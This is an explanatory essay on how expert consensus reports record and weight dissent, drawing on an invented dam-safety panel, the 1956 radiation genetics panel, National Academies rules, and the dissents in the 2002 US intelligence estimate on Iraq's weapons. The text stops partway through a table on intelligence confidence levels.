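# Recording and weighting dissenting expert views in consensus reports

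## What a consensus report is and how it can record disagreement

A consensus report is a report that a group of experts or agencies issues jointly as its agreed view. Governments ask for such reports when a decision depends on knowledge that ministers, legislators and voters lack, such as how much radiation a person can safely absorb, whether a foreign state is building weapons, how fast the seas will rise, or what an advanced AI system might do. If they consulted the experts one at a time, they would have to judge between them, which they are least equipped to do, so the experts argue among themselves and hand over the result. The US National Academies, a private body that advises the federal government on science under an 1863 charter from Congress, print a definition in the front matter of their reports. *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017),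 for example, defines a consensus report as one that documents the evidence-based consensus of a committee of experts and represents the institution's position.

Sometimes a few experts still disagree when the discussion ends. A dissent is a view, held by one or more participants, that rejects or qualifies a finding of the report. The group has to decide whether to mention the dissent, where to put it, and what to tell readers about the evidence behind it. These decisions determine how much outsiders can learn about the disagreement.

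### How a group comes to agree

"Consensus" can mean at least four procedures. One is unanimity, in which every member must actively endorse the text. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) notes that many scientific journals require this of co-authors, each of whom must endorse every part of a paper. Unanimity gives each member a veto, so the group tends to negotiate weaker wording that everyone will sign.

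Absence of objection is a weaker form of consensus than unanimity. The chair reads out a sentence, asks whether anyone objects, and treats silence as agreement. A member with doubts may stay silent because she is junior, tired, or outside her specialty, and the finished text will still look like a unanimous one.

A majority vote produces a count and an outvoted minority. The Many Smiles Collaboration, a psychology project in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions influence emotions, chose a similar approach before it started. Dang recounts that the final paper would reflect the majority's opinion, and members with substantial objections could publish them as a supplement.

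Finally, a chair can hear everyone out, decide what the evidence seems to support, and write the report. The text is likely to be more coherent than a committee's draft, but the other names on the cover show only that those people took part.

How strongly the absence of a dissent suggests that the members agreed therefore depends on the rules the group followed. It is fairly good evidence of agreement after a secret ballot, but poor evidence if the chair asked tired members for objections at a meeting.

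### One dissent in six places

In an invented case, twelve experts inspect an old dam. Ten conclude that its spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam, can pass the largest flood the valley can produce. The other two, both hydrologists, disagree. They have dated layers of silt upstream, and they think that floods a third larger than the panel's estimate came down the valley before anyone measured the river. The examples below show how this dispute would appear in each place the panel could record it.

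| Placement | What the panel prints |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The spillway can pass the largest flood the valley can produce. |
| Footnote | The same sentence, with a note at the foot of the page: Two members consider the flood estimate too low. |
| Box | The same sentence, next to a shaded box on old flood deposits, which describes the silt and ends: Members differ on how much weight to give this evidence. |
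| Appendix | The same sentence. On page 180, a signed statement of four pages in which the two hydrologists set out their layers, their dates and their higher estimate. |
| Summary | On page 1: Ten of twelve members conclude that the spillway is large enough. Two conclude, from old flood deposits, that a larger flood could overtop the dam. |
| Main text | In the chapter on floods: Seventy years of river gauging support the present estimate. Silt deposits point to larger floods before that, though their dates are uncertain. Ten members trust the gauges more, two the silt. Samples from other sites would narrow the difference. |

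If a report omits dissent, readers will wrongly believe that nobody who saw the evidence doubted the finding. Softening the finding to win everyone's agreement can also hide dissent. For example, if all twelve members of a panel sign a report saying that a spillway can "probably" pass the flood, readers cannot tell whether all twelve have a slight doubt or two have a serious one.

The footnote records that two members object but gives no reason, so readers cannot weigh the objection. The box gives the reason but leaves out the number of dissenters, and "members differ" could mean six against six. The appendix contains the whole argument in the dissenters' own words, but only readers who reach page 180 will see it, and the majority's answer may not appear anywhere. The summary reaches the minister who reads one page, but it gives her two sentences of similar length without indicating which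 view has more support. This invites false balance, in which readers think the views are more evenly supported than they are.

The main-text version is the most useful for an engineer, because it compares the reasons on each side and identifies the evidence that would help settle the disagreement. But the majority usually controls the draft, so the two hydrologists may find their view described in their opponents' words. A panel can also combine placements, for example by adding a line to the summary that points to the chapter.

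### Numbers, evidence and stakes

Readers of a divided report need to know how many people dissent, how strong their evidence is, and how serious an error would be. Readers can easily mistake the answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

The share of a panel that dissents depends on who was appointed, so two dissenters out of twelve do not imply a one-in-six chance that the spillway is too small. If four structural engineers who had never studied silt joined the majority, the share would fall to two in sixteen, although nobody would have learned anything about the river. A headcount therefore doesn't measure evidential weight, which is how much a view should move a reader, given the evidence, competence and independence behind it. If the ten in the majority all rely on one flood model, their votes together carry little more weight than the model does. If instead they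 re-dated the silt and found an error, little support remains for the two hydrologists' view. Formulas exist for combining experts' estimates by weight, but someone has to justify the weights.

The stakes of a disagreement are separate from the strength of the evidence. Suppose a larger spillway costs $20 million and the failure of the dam would cost $2 billion. A reader sides with the majority and gives the dissenting hydrologists only a 10% chance of being right. If they are right, she estimates a 20% chance that a flood will overtop the dam during its remaining life. That makes a 2% chance of failure and an expected loss of $40 million, twice the price of the spillway. She can therefore think the dissenters are probably wrong and still decide to build the larger spillway, because wrongly dismissing them would cost far more than building a spillway that wasn't needed. A panel that omits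 a dissent because it seems unlikely to be right has made this calculation for the reader, perhaps without noticing.

### The case for one voice, and the radiation panel of 1956

The argument for a single message is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Agreement can be valuable regardless of what people agree on. A country benefits when everyone drives on the same side of the road, and Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, calls such gains convergence values. Agreeing on public advice in an emergency has some of the same value. Scientists also face organised campaigns that present any disagreement among them as proof that they know nothing. Dang, who favours publishing dissent, cites research in which even modest scientific disagreement lowered public support for environmental policy.

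Experts may also hide disagreement for less flattering reasons. The philosopher John Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, compares experts who speak with one voice to parents who put aside their differences in front of the children. He adds that experts may be protecting their own standing. When they openly contest each other's knowledge, they make others wonder whether any of them has it, and a group without a good track record can't answer by pointing to past successes.

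*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines how a panel of geneticists weighed reaching a consensus against reporting accurately how far its members differed. The National Academy of Sciences convened the panel in the 1950s, when fallout from bomb tests had alarmed the public, to advise on how much radiation people could accept. In 1956 the panel published an agreed position on matters such as the amount of mutation that a given dose would probably cause. It told readers that geneticists agreed on the fundamentals but differed over exact figures, without saying how large the differences were. According to Dellsén's summary of Beatty's findings in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the panel withheld how much its members disagreed about the degree of uncertainty and the right way to calculate the results, apparently for fear of losing its authority on the main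 questions.

The panel's members each estimated how many children in later generations radiation would harm. According to the toxicologist Edward Calabrese, in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), the estimates diverged wildly and the panel chose not to share them. He also accuses the panel of falsifying the research record. That charge is his own, and it belongs to a long campaign. *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, an article about a geneticist whose early work Calabrese also attacked, describes a "barrage" of such papers against scientists who were no longer alive to reply. Accepting that the panel withheld the range of estimates does not require accepting that it committed fraud.

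Part of the disagreement was not technical. *Of Epistemes and Insects* includes panel member James Crow's later recollection that the main dispute concerned "genetic load", a measure of the total harm from mutations based on their effect on Darwinian fitness (survival and reproduction). Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness. Hermann Muller, the Nobel laureate on the panel, saw the difficulty but knew no other way to estimate the total harm far into the future. As a compromise, the report included the argument but did not rely on it alone. But legislators might reasonably want a say in what should count as harm to future people. We don't know whether the public would have trusted the panel less if it had printed the estimates in 1956.

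### The case for showing disagreement

Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, reject the assumption behind the panel's silence, that a lack of unanimity is a good reason to doubt a group of scientists, though there can be other good reasons. They argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation that produced it, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss improves the deliberation. Demanding unanimity makes deliberation worse, because it gives members a reason to stop arguing early and hide their remaining disagreements.

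Beatty and Moore instead propose "deliberative acceptance". They build on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which members let a view stand as the group's whatever each of them privately believes. Their version is partly substantive and partly procedural. In the dam case, the two hydrologists might agree that the panel had heard their evidence properly and that the majority's finding could stand as the panel's, while saying openly that they think it mistaken. The scientists would still speak as one, but their joint claim would be narrower and more honest than a claim of shared belief.

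Beatty and Moore's argument depends on the minority view being "non-dismissible". Someone must first judge whether the minority has evidence, such as dated silt, or only a hunch. The argument therefore removes a bad reason for hiding dissent, but it doesn't establish how much weight any particular dissent deserves.

Fuerstein argues that agreement among scientists gives readers a reason to believe a claim only if the scientists reached it by responding to the evidence. If they adjust their claims to look united, their agreement is no longer a reason to believe them. On a complicated question, a complete absence of dissent may even look suspicious.

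Dellsén turns that suspicion into a piece of probability. Let C mean that the experts agree on a main finding, J that the evidence really justifies it, and D that they disagree on related questions. Seeing D should raise a layperson's confidence in J, given C, exactly when

P(D | C and J) > P(D | C and not J).

That is, visible disagreement must be more likely among experts whose consensus is justified than among those whose consensus is not. Dellsén thinks this is plausible because a group that agrees on an unjustified theory probably agrees easily on anything. In an invented example, a reader starts out 70% confident that a consensus is justified, and expects side disputes in 80% of groups whose consensus is justified and 40% of the others. If she sees such disputes, her confidence should rise to about 82% (0.56 divided by 0.68). The argument covers only disagreement on related questions,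 so it applies to the radiation panel, which agreed on its main points and differed over the calculations, but not to a panel whose members dissent from the main finding.

For that case Dang recommends publishing a minority report alongside the majority's, modeled on US Supreme Court dissents. Readers can then see which reasons the majority rejected. The drafters may also write more carefully. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that nothing did more than an impressive dissent to make the author of a majority opinion refine and clarify her draft. Because drafters would take this care before publication, a right to dissent could improve a report even if nobody uses it.

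Experts seldom write minority reports, even when they are allowed to. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran panels on disputed medical questions that issued more than 160 reports but only three minority reports, although the panels allowed them. The Many Smiles Collaboration produced none, because its members could settle their differences in the main text. Dang uses these figures to answer the worry that dissents would multiply. But the numbers could also be low because members with doubts kept quiet, and Dang grants that scientific norms push hard towards agreement.

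Dang's answers to two other objections are weaker. The first is that fringe views will flourish. She argues that they won't as long as the members respond to reasons and care about the truth, but the objection is about groups where some members don't. The second is that commercial interests might use a minority report to manufacture doubt, as the tobacco industry did with research on smoking. Dang would require signatures, and she concedes that the method may not suit every group.

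### A standing rule: the US National Academies

The Academies, the institution behind the 1956 panel, have since put a right to dissent in writing. EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) reprints their booklets for committee members and reviewers, one of them revised in 2005. A study committee typically has 10 to 20 members, deliberates in private and answers to anonymous outside reviewers. Members should strive for consensus, but not if that would substantially weaken their analysis. The booklet for members adds that explaining a disagreement may be more valuable in the long run than a unanimous conclusion too limited to help anyone.

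Under the rule, the committee must first address disagreements "forthrightly" in the report itself. As a last resort, a member may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, which goes in an appendix, and the committee must mention it in the introductory text and the table of contents. The dissent must stay within the committee's assignment and may not misrepresent the majority or include other inaccuracies. One such dissent, the National Academies' *Minority Statement* at the back of a report on misconduct in science, objects that the committee had not agreed on a definition of misconduct, which undercut its aim of drawing clear boundaries around the term.

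The rule favours the majority's text in two ways. First, the committee must answer its reviewers in writing, and an independent monitor checks the answers, while a dissenter receives the reviewers' comments but does not have to reply formally. The dissent is therefore published with less testing, and a sceptical reader may fairly discount it for that. Second, the guidelines do not require the summary to mention a dissent, even though they describe it as the part for people who will not read the rest.

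Other bodies allow much less. Under its *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*, a US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, accepted dissents only from voting members. They had to give their names and affiliations and explain why they voted against a specific recommendation. A dissent could be no longer than one page, however many members signed it, which left little room for supporting evidence.

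The National Academies' current review guidelines ask committees to consider alternative viewpoints and require every author to approve the revised draft. They no longer include the old passage on dissent. Another document may well preserve a member's right to refuse to join the consensus and still appear in the report, but a reviewer would not learn of that right from these guidelines alone.

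## The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on one question. In 2002 the agencies wrote these estimates under the Director of Central Intelligence, who also headed the CIA. Like a member of a National Academies committee, an agency that still disagreed could record its own view. Officials called this "taking a footnote", even when the dissent appeared in a box or an annex.

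Agencies were reluctant to dissent in footnotes. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, Robert Carlin compares such dissents to unpleasant noises at a banquet. Carlin, who headed a division of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) until 2002, thinks INR probably took more footnotes for its size than any other intelligence agency. Analysts elsewhere were often willing to dissent, but their superiors lost their nerve, and some agencies kept quiet in the hope that INR would object for them. Drafters sometimes reworded a disputed passage late in the process so that a footnote looked pointless, although nobody had resolved the dispute. According to Carlin, footnotes were meant to leave a record, and no one expected them to change anyone's mind.

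In Frontline's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate*, a set of interviews posted in 2006, Senator Bob Graham recalls learning in late summer 2002 that no estimate on Iraq's weapons existed, although Congress would soon vote on a war. The Senate Intelligence Committee demanded one, and the agencies wrote it in a few weeks. The UK's Iraq Inquiry dates the estimate to 1 October and its public version to 4 October. Later that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*, the Senate voted 77 to 23 and the House 296 to 133 to authorise force.

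*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) ran to about 90 pages and opened with a summary called the Key Judgments. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, told Frontline that dissents filled at least 10 of those pages. The parts the White House later declassified contain four disputes.

| Dissenter and subject | Majority's claim | Place of the dissent |
|---|---|---|
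| INR on the nuclear programme | Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme (Key Judgments) | Box at the end of the Key Judgments, with a pointer to it in their opening paragraph |
| Energy Department and INR on aluminum tubes | Iraq wants the tubes for enriching uranium (Key Judgments) | Energy: in brackets directly after the claim. INR: in the same box as its nuclear dissent, and again in an annex |
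| Air Force on drones | Iraq is developing a drone, probably to deliver biological weapons (Key Judgments) | Separate bullet in the Key Judgments |
| INR on African uranium | Iraq is trying to buy uranium ore (page 24) | Last sentence of INR's text in the annex (page 84) |

### The nuclear programme

Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme around December 1998, when UN inspectors left, and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. A confidence level is a grade, such as low, moderate or high, for how well a judgment is supported.

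INR's objection concerned the standard of proof. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to keep and acquire the means to build them. But it did not think the known activities made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full programme, and it refused to predict when a programme it could not see would produce a bomb. INR reached this judgment from roughly the same evidence as the other agencies, with no secret source of its own.

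The way the agencies had reached their view supported INR's caution. President Bush later appointed the Robb-Silberman commission to explain what had gone wrong. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, reports that as late as December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps towards rebuilding the nuclear program. They changed their minds after March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was seeking high-strength aluminum tubes. INR pointed out in its box that the tubes were central to the argument that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

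The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's purchases of magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. INR called the uranium reports highly dubious, and according to the Robb-Silberman commission no agency except Energy gave them significant weight. The government's nuclear specialists had therefore rejected the majority's main evidence and relied partly on reports that almost nobody else trusted. Readers had to compare the dissents themselves to discover this, because the Key Judgments recorded only that Energy agreed with the conclusion and disagreed about the tubes.

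After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability since 1991. Its ability to do so had decayed, although Saddam remained interested in resuming the work once sanctions ended. INR had come closer to this finding than the majority, but it had still described a "limited effort", which was more than the group found.

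### The aluminum tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-turning tube called a rotor. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes for rotors. The Energy Department and INR thought the tubes were probably casings for artillery rockets.

The Energy Department based its case on engineering. Its Oak Ridge laboratory tested the tubes and found that a centrifuge could use them but would perform poorly with them. A prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War could separate uranium four to five times as well. As the Robb-Silberman commission recounts, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the poorer centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and no country pursuing a bomb had run so many. Energy also thought the tube walls were too thick. The majority treated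 the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, but a US manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for a similar tube made to less exacting tolerances.

The rocket explanation was even simpler, because the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

The majority missed this partly because it had experts too. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes highly unlikely to be rocket casings, which made CIA analysts more confident. Yet the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, although Energy had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket on which the Iraqi one was based, but the agency declined because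 it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Weighting the two sides by reputation would have told readers little, since Energy was the authority on centrifuges and the Army center was the authority on rockets. Readers needed to know what each had checked. Counting agencies would have misled them further. At the meeting to agree the text, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite imagery sided with the CIA and DIA. This made the count four to two, but the two additional agencies had no special knowledge of rotors. The two dissenters were not fully independent either, because INR accepted Energy's technical judgment, though it added its own observations about how many tubes Iraq wanted and how openly it was shopping for them.

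All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* serve as rotors. In briefings, the CIA acknowledged the dispute but also stressed this agreement. According to the commission, this agreement about capability led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence of what Iraq intended.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets best explained the purchases and found no evidence of a centrifuge project based on the tubes. Some details did not fit this explanation well. Just before the war, for example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while trying to buy better ones abroad, which the group attributed largely to bureaucracy and fear of superiors. The commission thought an even-handed assessment at the time should have favoured rockets.

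### Drones and African uranium

The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance rejected the claim that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. The director argued that the small size of Iraq's new drone strongly suggested it was mainly for reconnaissance, although almost any such aircraft could carry an agent. The dissent came from the service that knew most about aircraft, and the Key Judgments stated it and its reason in two sentences. The Robb-Silberman commission later listed the majority's view of the drones among the judgments that were wrong.

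The uranium dispute looked much less important in October 2002. On page 24 of the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to procure uranium ore and yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. They cited a foreign government's report that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons, under a deal that could cover up to 500 tons. They could not confirm that any uranium had arrived, and they left the subject out of the Key Judgments. INR's objection appeared 60 pages later, at the end of a passage on aluminum tubes. The bureau called the claims "highly dubious" in a single sentence and gave no reason.

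INR was right but had not proved it. Carl Ford, the bureau's director at the time, told Frontline that nobody, including his own office, had examined the documents behind the Niger report. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they were forgeries. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find that a Ugandan businessman had made one offer of uranium, which Iraq appears to have turned down because of the sanctions.

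### What no agency disputed

In the first paragraph of the Key Judgments, the agencies stated without qualification that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. No agency disputed this in the declassified dissents. INR's boxed dissent covered only the nuclear programme, and the Air Force disputed only the purpose of the drones, so a senator who sided with every dissenter would still have concluded that Iraq had banned weapons.

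The Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpiles, no mobile biological factories and no substantial chemical stockpiles. Almost all the agencies' information about the supposed mobile factories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

Some intelligence officers did doubt Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division, told Frontline about angry meetings at which his staff challenged Curveball's credibility. But the agencies had largely finished drafting the estimate by the time he was asked to look into the source, and the CIA endorsed the text. By custom, footnotes recorded the dissents of whole agencies, so there was no obvious place for a doubt that divided the CIA internally. Better placement of dissents would not have helped in this case, because the estimate contained none about Curveball.

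In July 2004, the Senate committee criticized much more of the estimate than the disputed passages. It found that the main judgments on Iraq's weapons either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

### What the president and his staff saw

The president received a one-page summary. Waas (2006) reports in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* that it mentioned the dispute over the tubes, which most agencies linked to uranium enrichment, while INR and Energy thought they were more likely meant for conventional weapons. Several senior officials told Waas that Bush read the page with George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, present. The White House refused to declassify it, so this part of the account depends on unnamed sources. However, the Robb-Silberman commission also quotes the summary, including INR's judgement that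 the evidence showed "at most" a limited effort to rebuild the nuclear programme. That sounds more sceptical than the "at least a limited effort" in INR's box in the estimate.

Less than a week after receiving the summary, Bush cited the tubes in a speech in Cincinnati as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. He did not mention the disagreement. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, he added that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

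By July the White House had to explain that sentence. In *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003), Rice, the national security adviser, described INR's objection as "a kind of a standard INR footnote", 59 pages away from the bulk of the estimate. She said nobody had passed on doubts about the underlying intelligence to the president or to her. If Waas is right, Bush had been told of doubts about the tubes. Rice also said that INR had not dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but INR had rejected that view in its box.

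A week later the White House released the Key Judgments and an anonymous official took questions. Reporters asked how Bush and Rice could have missed the warning. According to the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), he replied, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document." When a reporter objected that the first paragraph referred readers to INR's view, the official answered that INR had written mostly about tubes and reached uranium only in its last sentence. Both had partly confused INR's box with its text on page 84. The first paragraph refers readers to the box, where INR does not discuss uranium. The uranium sentence is on page 84, which the Key Judgments also cite for INR's view, in a list of confidence levels. But that citation is in an entry on when Iraq might have a bomb, so nobody would have followed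 it to learn about Niger.

The official's second defence, which is more relevant to the placement of dissents, was that policymakers relied on what the majority of agencies believed, "not the footnotes". He added that if Bush had to disclose every dissent, he would also have to announce that one of his advisers had wanted a slightly smaller tax cut. The comparison is poor, because INR was disputing a fact, while the tax adviser would only have preferred another policy. But the defence implies that policymakers would disregard a minority view wherever it appeared in the report.

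On 22 July Dan Bartlett, a presidential aide who now referred to the earlier briefing as his own, read the dissent differently again, treating INR's careful concession as support for the majority. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Dan Bartlett and Steve Hadley* (2003), he said that even INR believed there was an effort to rebuild the programme, only a less robust one.

### Warnings outside the estimate

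At the same briefing, deputy national security adviser Stephen Hadley disclosed that Tenet had telephoned him in early October 2002, days after Tenet's agencies approved the uranium passage, and asked him to remove a similar claim from the Cincinnati speech. The CIA had also sent the White House two memos. Hadley deleted the sentence after the agency called the amount disputed, noted weaknesses in the evidence, and said that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium oxide.

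The CIA had addressed the warnings to both Hadley and the chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, but by January both men had forgotten them. The speechwriters took the uranium claim from the estimate. Before the speech, staff decided to name public sources for its claims, so they attributed this one to a British document, and the CIA cleared it. Hadley accepted responsibility but said that a vetting process could not depend on what people remembered from three and a half months before.

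Secretary of State Colin Powell handled the same disputes differently. In his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he left out African uranium and acknowledged disagreement about the tubes, though he endorsed Tenet's view that at least some were for a nuclear programme. INR was part of Powell's department. His chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, told Frontline that aides explained the competing laboratory tests to Powell, who became uneasy and decided to qualify the claim. Because Powell had people around him who could explain the dissent, he did not depend on finding it in the estimate.

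Other senior officials also continued to hear about the tubes dispute. Waas describes a memo of 10 January 2003, sent to Rice, Vice President Dick Cheney and dozens of others, that included the views of INR, Energy and the international inspectors. The Robb-Silberman commission found that the CIA continued to tell policymakers during these months that the agencies disagreed, but also told them that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. Readers who believed this could treat the dissenters' best evidence as a successful Iraqi deception.

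### Congress and the public

Members of Congress could read the full estimate only in a secure room. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* cites a 2004 Washington Post article reporting that at most six senators and a few House members had signed in and read past the five-page summary. In a later survey, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the document before the vote, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. Jackson, writing for FactCheck.org, suspects that 22 is too high, since by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate. By either count, most senators voted without reading the full text.

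These figures concern the full text, so they don't show how many members saw the tubes dissent. The Key Judgments, which took only minutes to read, included Energy's disagreement and INR's box but not the uranium dissent.

Everyone without a security clearance had to rely on the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it with the classified estimate. The CIA removed every reference to the dissents by INR, Energy and the Air Force. Where whole agencies had disagreed, it wrote that "most analysts" held a view, and it explained only once why some did not. It also dropped the list of confidence levels and deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, so the judgment that Iraq "has continued" its weapons programmes became a statement of fact.

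Carnegie notes that some of the CIA's changes made the estimate less alarming, such as cutting the probable size of Iraq's chemical stockpile. David Kay, who later led the Iraq Survey Group, told Frontline that the difference between the two versions was practically trivial, but he was looking for new evidence about Iraqi weapons and found little in either. The missing dissents mattered a great deal for voters trying to judge how far to trust the claims.

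According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee criticized these alterations more sharply than anything else in the public version. One alteration removed an admission, at the start of a sentence on chemical weapons, that the agencies had little specific information. Graham recalls asking for the classified estimate with only its secrets removed and receiving what he considered a wholly new document. He could not tell the public what was missing because the original was still secret. McLaughlin gives a more innocent explanation. Officials had written the public paper before the estimate, after a request that he thinks came in the summer of 2002. It had no summary, so they hurriedly added part of the estimate. He also remembers some reference in the public paper to the dispute over the tubes. Paul Pillar, an intelligence officer who worked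 on the paper, later concluded that its purpose was to strengthen the case for war, and he regretted his part in it.

### Did the footnotes bury the truth?

The estimate printed the dissent on the tubes about as prominently as it could have. Energy's dissent appeared in the same bullet as the claim it disputed, and INR explained its own view at length a few pages later. Many people mistakenly believe that the dissenters, who were right, went unnoticed because their views were in the footnotes. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA officer, told Frontline that the dissent on the tubes was a very small footnote at the end of the report. If Waas's account is right, the president also read about the disagreement in a one-page summary. He still used the tubes in his case for war without mentioning the dispute.

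The uranium dissent fits the popular version better. INR's dissenting sentence appeared 60 pages from the claim, under a heading about tubes. The speechwriters took the claim from the estimate, where page 24 included a warning that the agencies could not confirm any delivery, but no sign that one of them doubted the whole story. A note on that page might have helped. The CIA's memos worked in October but were forgotten by January, whereas a note would still have been beside the claim when someone came back for it.

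Even so, the two cases do not show whether a dissent's placement affects how readers treat it. Two agencies backed the tubes dissent, which gave detailed reasons and concerned the majority's main evidence. The uranium dissent was one unexplained sentence about a minor point. If readers had treated the two dissents differently, any of these differences could have been the reason. Both disputed claims eventually appeared in presidential speeches.

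The readers had also already made up their minds. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Bush cited the tubes at the United Nations on 12 September, weeks before the estimate existed. Pillar, who thought the decision for war had clearly been made by then, told Frontline that the estimate did not cause the war, since the administration had not asked for it. The readers' behavior shows only that giving a dissent prominence could not make people repeat it in public once they had settled on a policy. It is weak evidence of how prominence affects undecided readers.

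Officials also had a reason to discount the dissents even after considering them. In 1991 inspectors had found Iraq much closer to a bomb than the agencies had believed, and the White House argued that it could not risk another surprise like that. As in the dam example, high stakes could justify acting on a disputed view, but officials should have said that it was disputed. Bush said in Cincinnati that nobody knew exactly how close Iraq was to a weapon, but he presented the tubes as though their purpose were settled.

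Undecided members of Congress would be a better test of the dissents' influence, if anyone knew which of them had read the dissents and how they voted. Even then, a higher share of "no" votes among the readers would not prove that the dissents had persuaded them, because senators who already doubted the case for war had more reason to go to the secure room and read all 90 pages.

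## US intelligence assessments since 2004, with dissent in the main text

In December 2004 Congress transferred responsibility for National Intelligence Estimates from the head of the CIA to a new Director of National Intelligence. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* created the position, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* explains that the act made the director responsible for coordinating the agencies' estimates. Section 1019 of the act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, also requires the director to appoint someone to ensure that finished reports are objective and independent of politics. Another section provides for an ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

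According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the law requires an estimate to include the agencies' alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". The Council is the National Intelligence Council, which manages the writing of estimates, so the body whose draft an agency disputes also decides whether readers learn of the dispute.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, contains the detailed rules and replaced a 2007 version. Analysts must consider significant differences of judgment, such as those between two agencies, and report them to the officials they write for. They must also assess plausible alternatives to their own explanation, especially when an unlikely event could have large effects. But the directive does not say where a dissent should go, and an agency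 could argue that a sentence on page 84 satisfies it. Congress has since added supervision, including a training requirement that it amended in December 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The people who ran the estimates moved dissents into the main text.

### How the Council changed its practice

Thomas Fingar, who became chairman of the Council in 2005, came from INR, the State Department bureau that had often dissented from earlier estimates. In *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*, a talk from February 2008, Fingar (2008) recalled taking hundreds of dissents on the bureau's behalf. Analysts elsewhere would tell him that they agreed with him although their agency did not, and offer to hold his coat while he fought. He blamed a process in which people chose the best judgment by a show of hands, though many of them knew little about the subject.

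A month later Fingar told the Council on Foreign Relations that his staff had "abandoned the drive for consensus". Drafters now looked for disagreements early. When they found differing views, usually two, they set out each one prominently and gave the reasons for it. Previously they had described the majority view and noted that someone dissented. Fingar wanted readers to judge a view by its argument rather than by how many agencies held it. He also thought that the disagreement itself often mattered more than who was right, because it signaled to policymakers that the evidence was thin.

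Fingar expected this to produce more disagreements and was surprised to get fewer. He said that once analysts had to spell out their reasons, some of them understood why a colleague had reached a different view and changed their own. He gave no figures, and dissents could also have fallen because some analysts decided that defending an objection in writing wasn't worth the trouble. When the Robb-Silberman commission recommended in 2005 that the agencies flag their disagreements clearly, Robert Carlin, the former INR division chief, answered that the idea came up now and again and rarely seemed to work.

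The CIA's public paper on Iraq left out the dissents, which Fingar called an example of spin. In October 2007 Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, made it his policy to keep Key Judgments secret. If the government published them, it had to reproduce the original and remove only what would expose sources and methods. Any dissent in the classified Key Judgments would then normally reach the public too.

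### What a confidence level measures

The agencies had used confidence levels in the Iraq estimate without explaining them. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, has a page of definitions before the Key Judgments.

| Level | Basis of the judgment |
|---|---|
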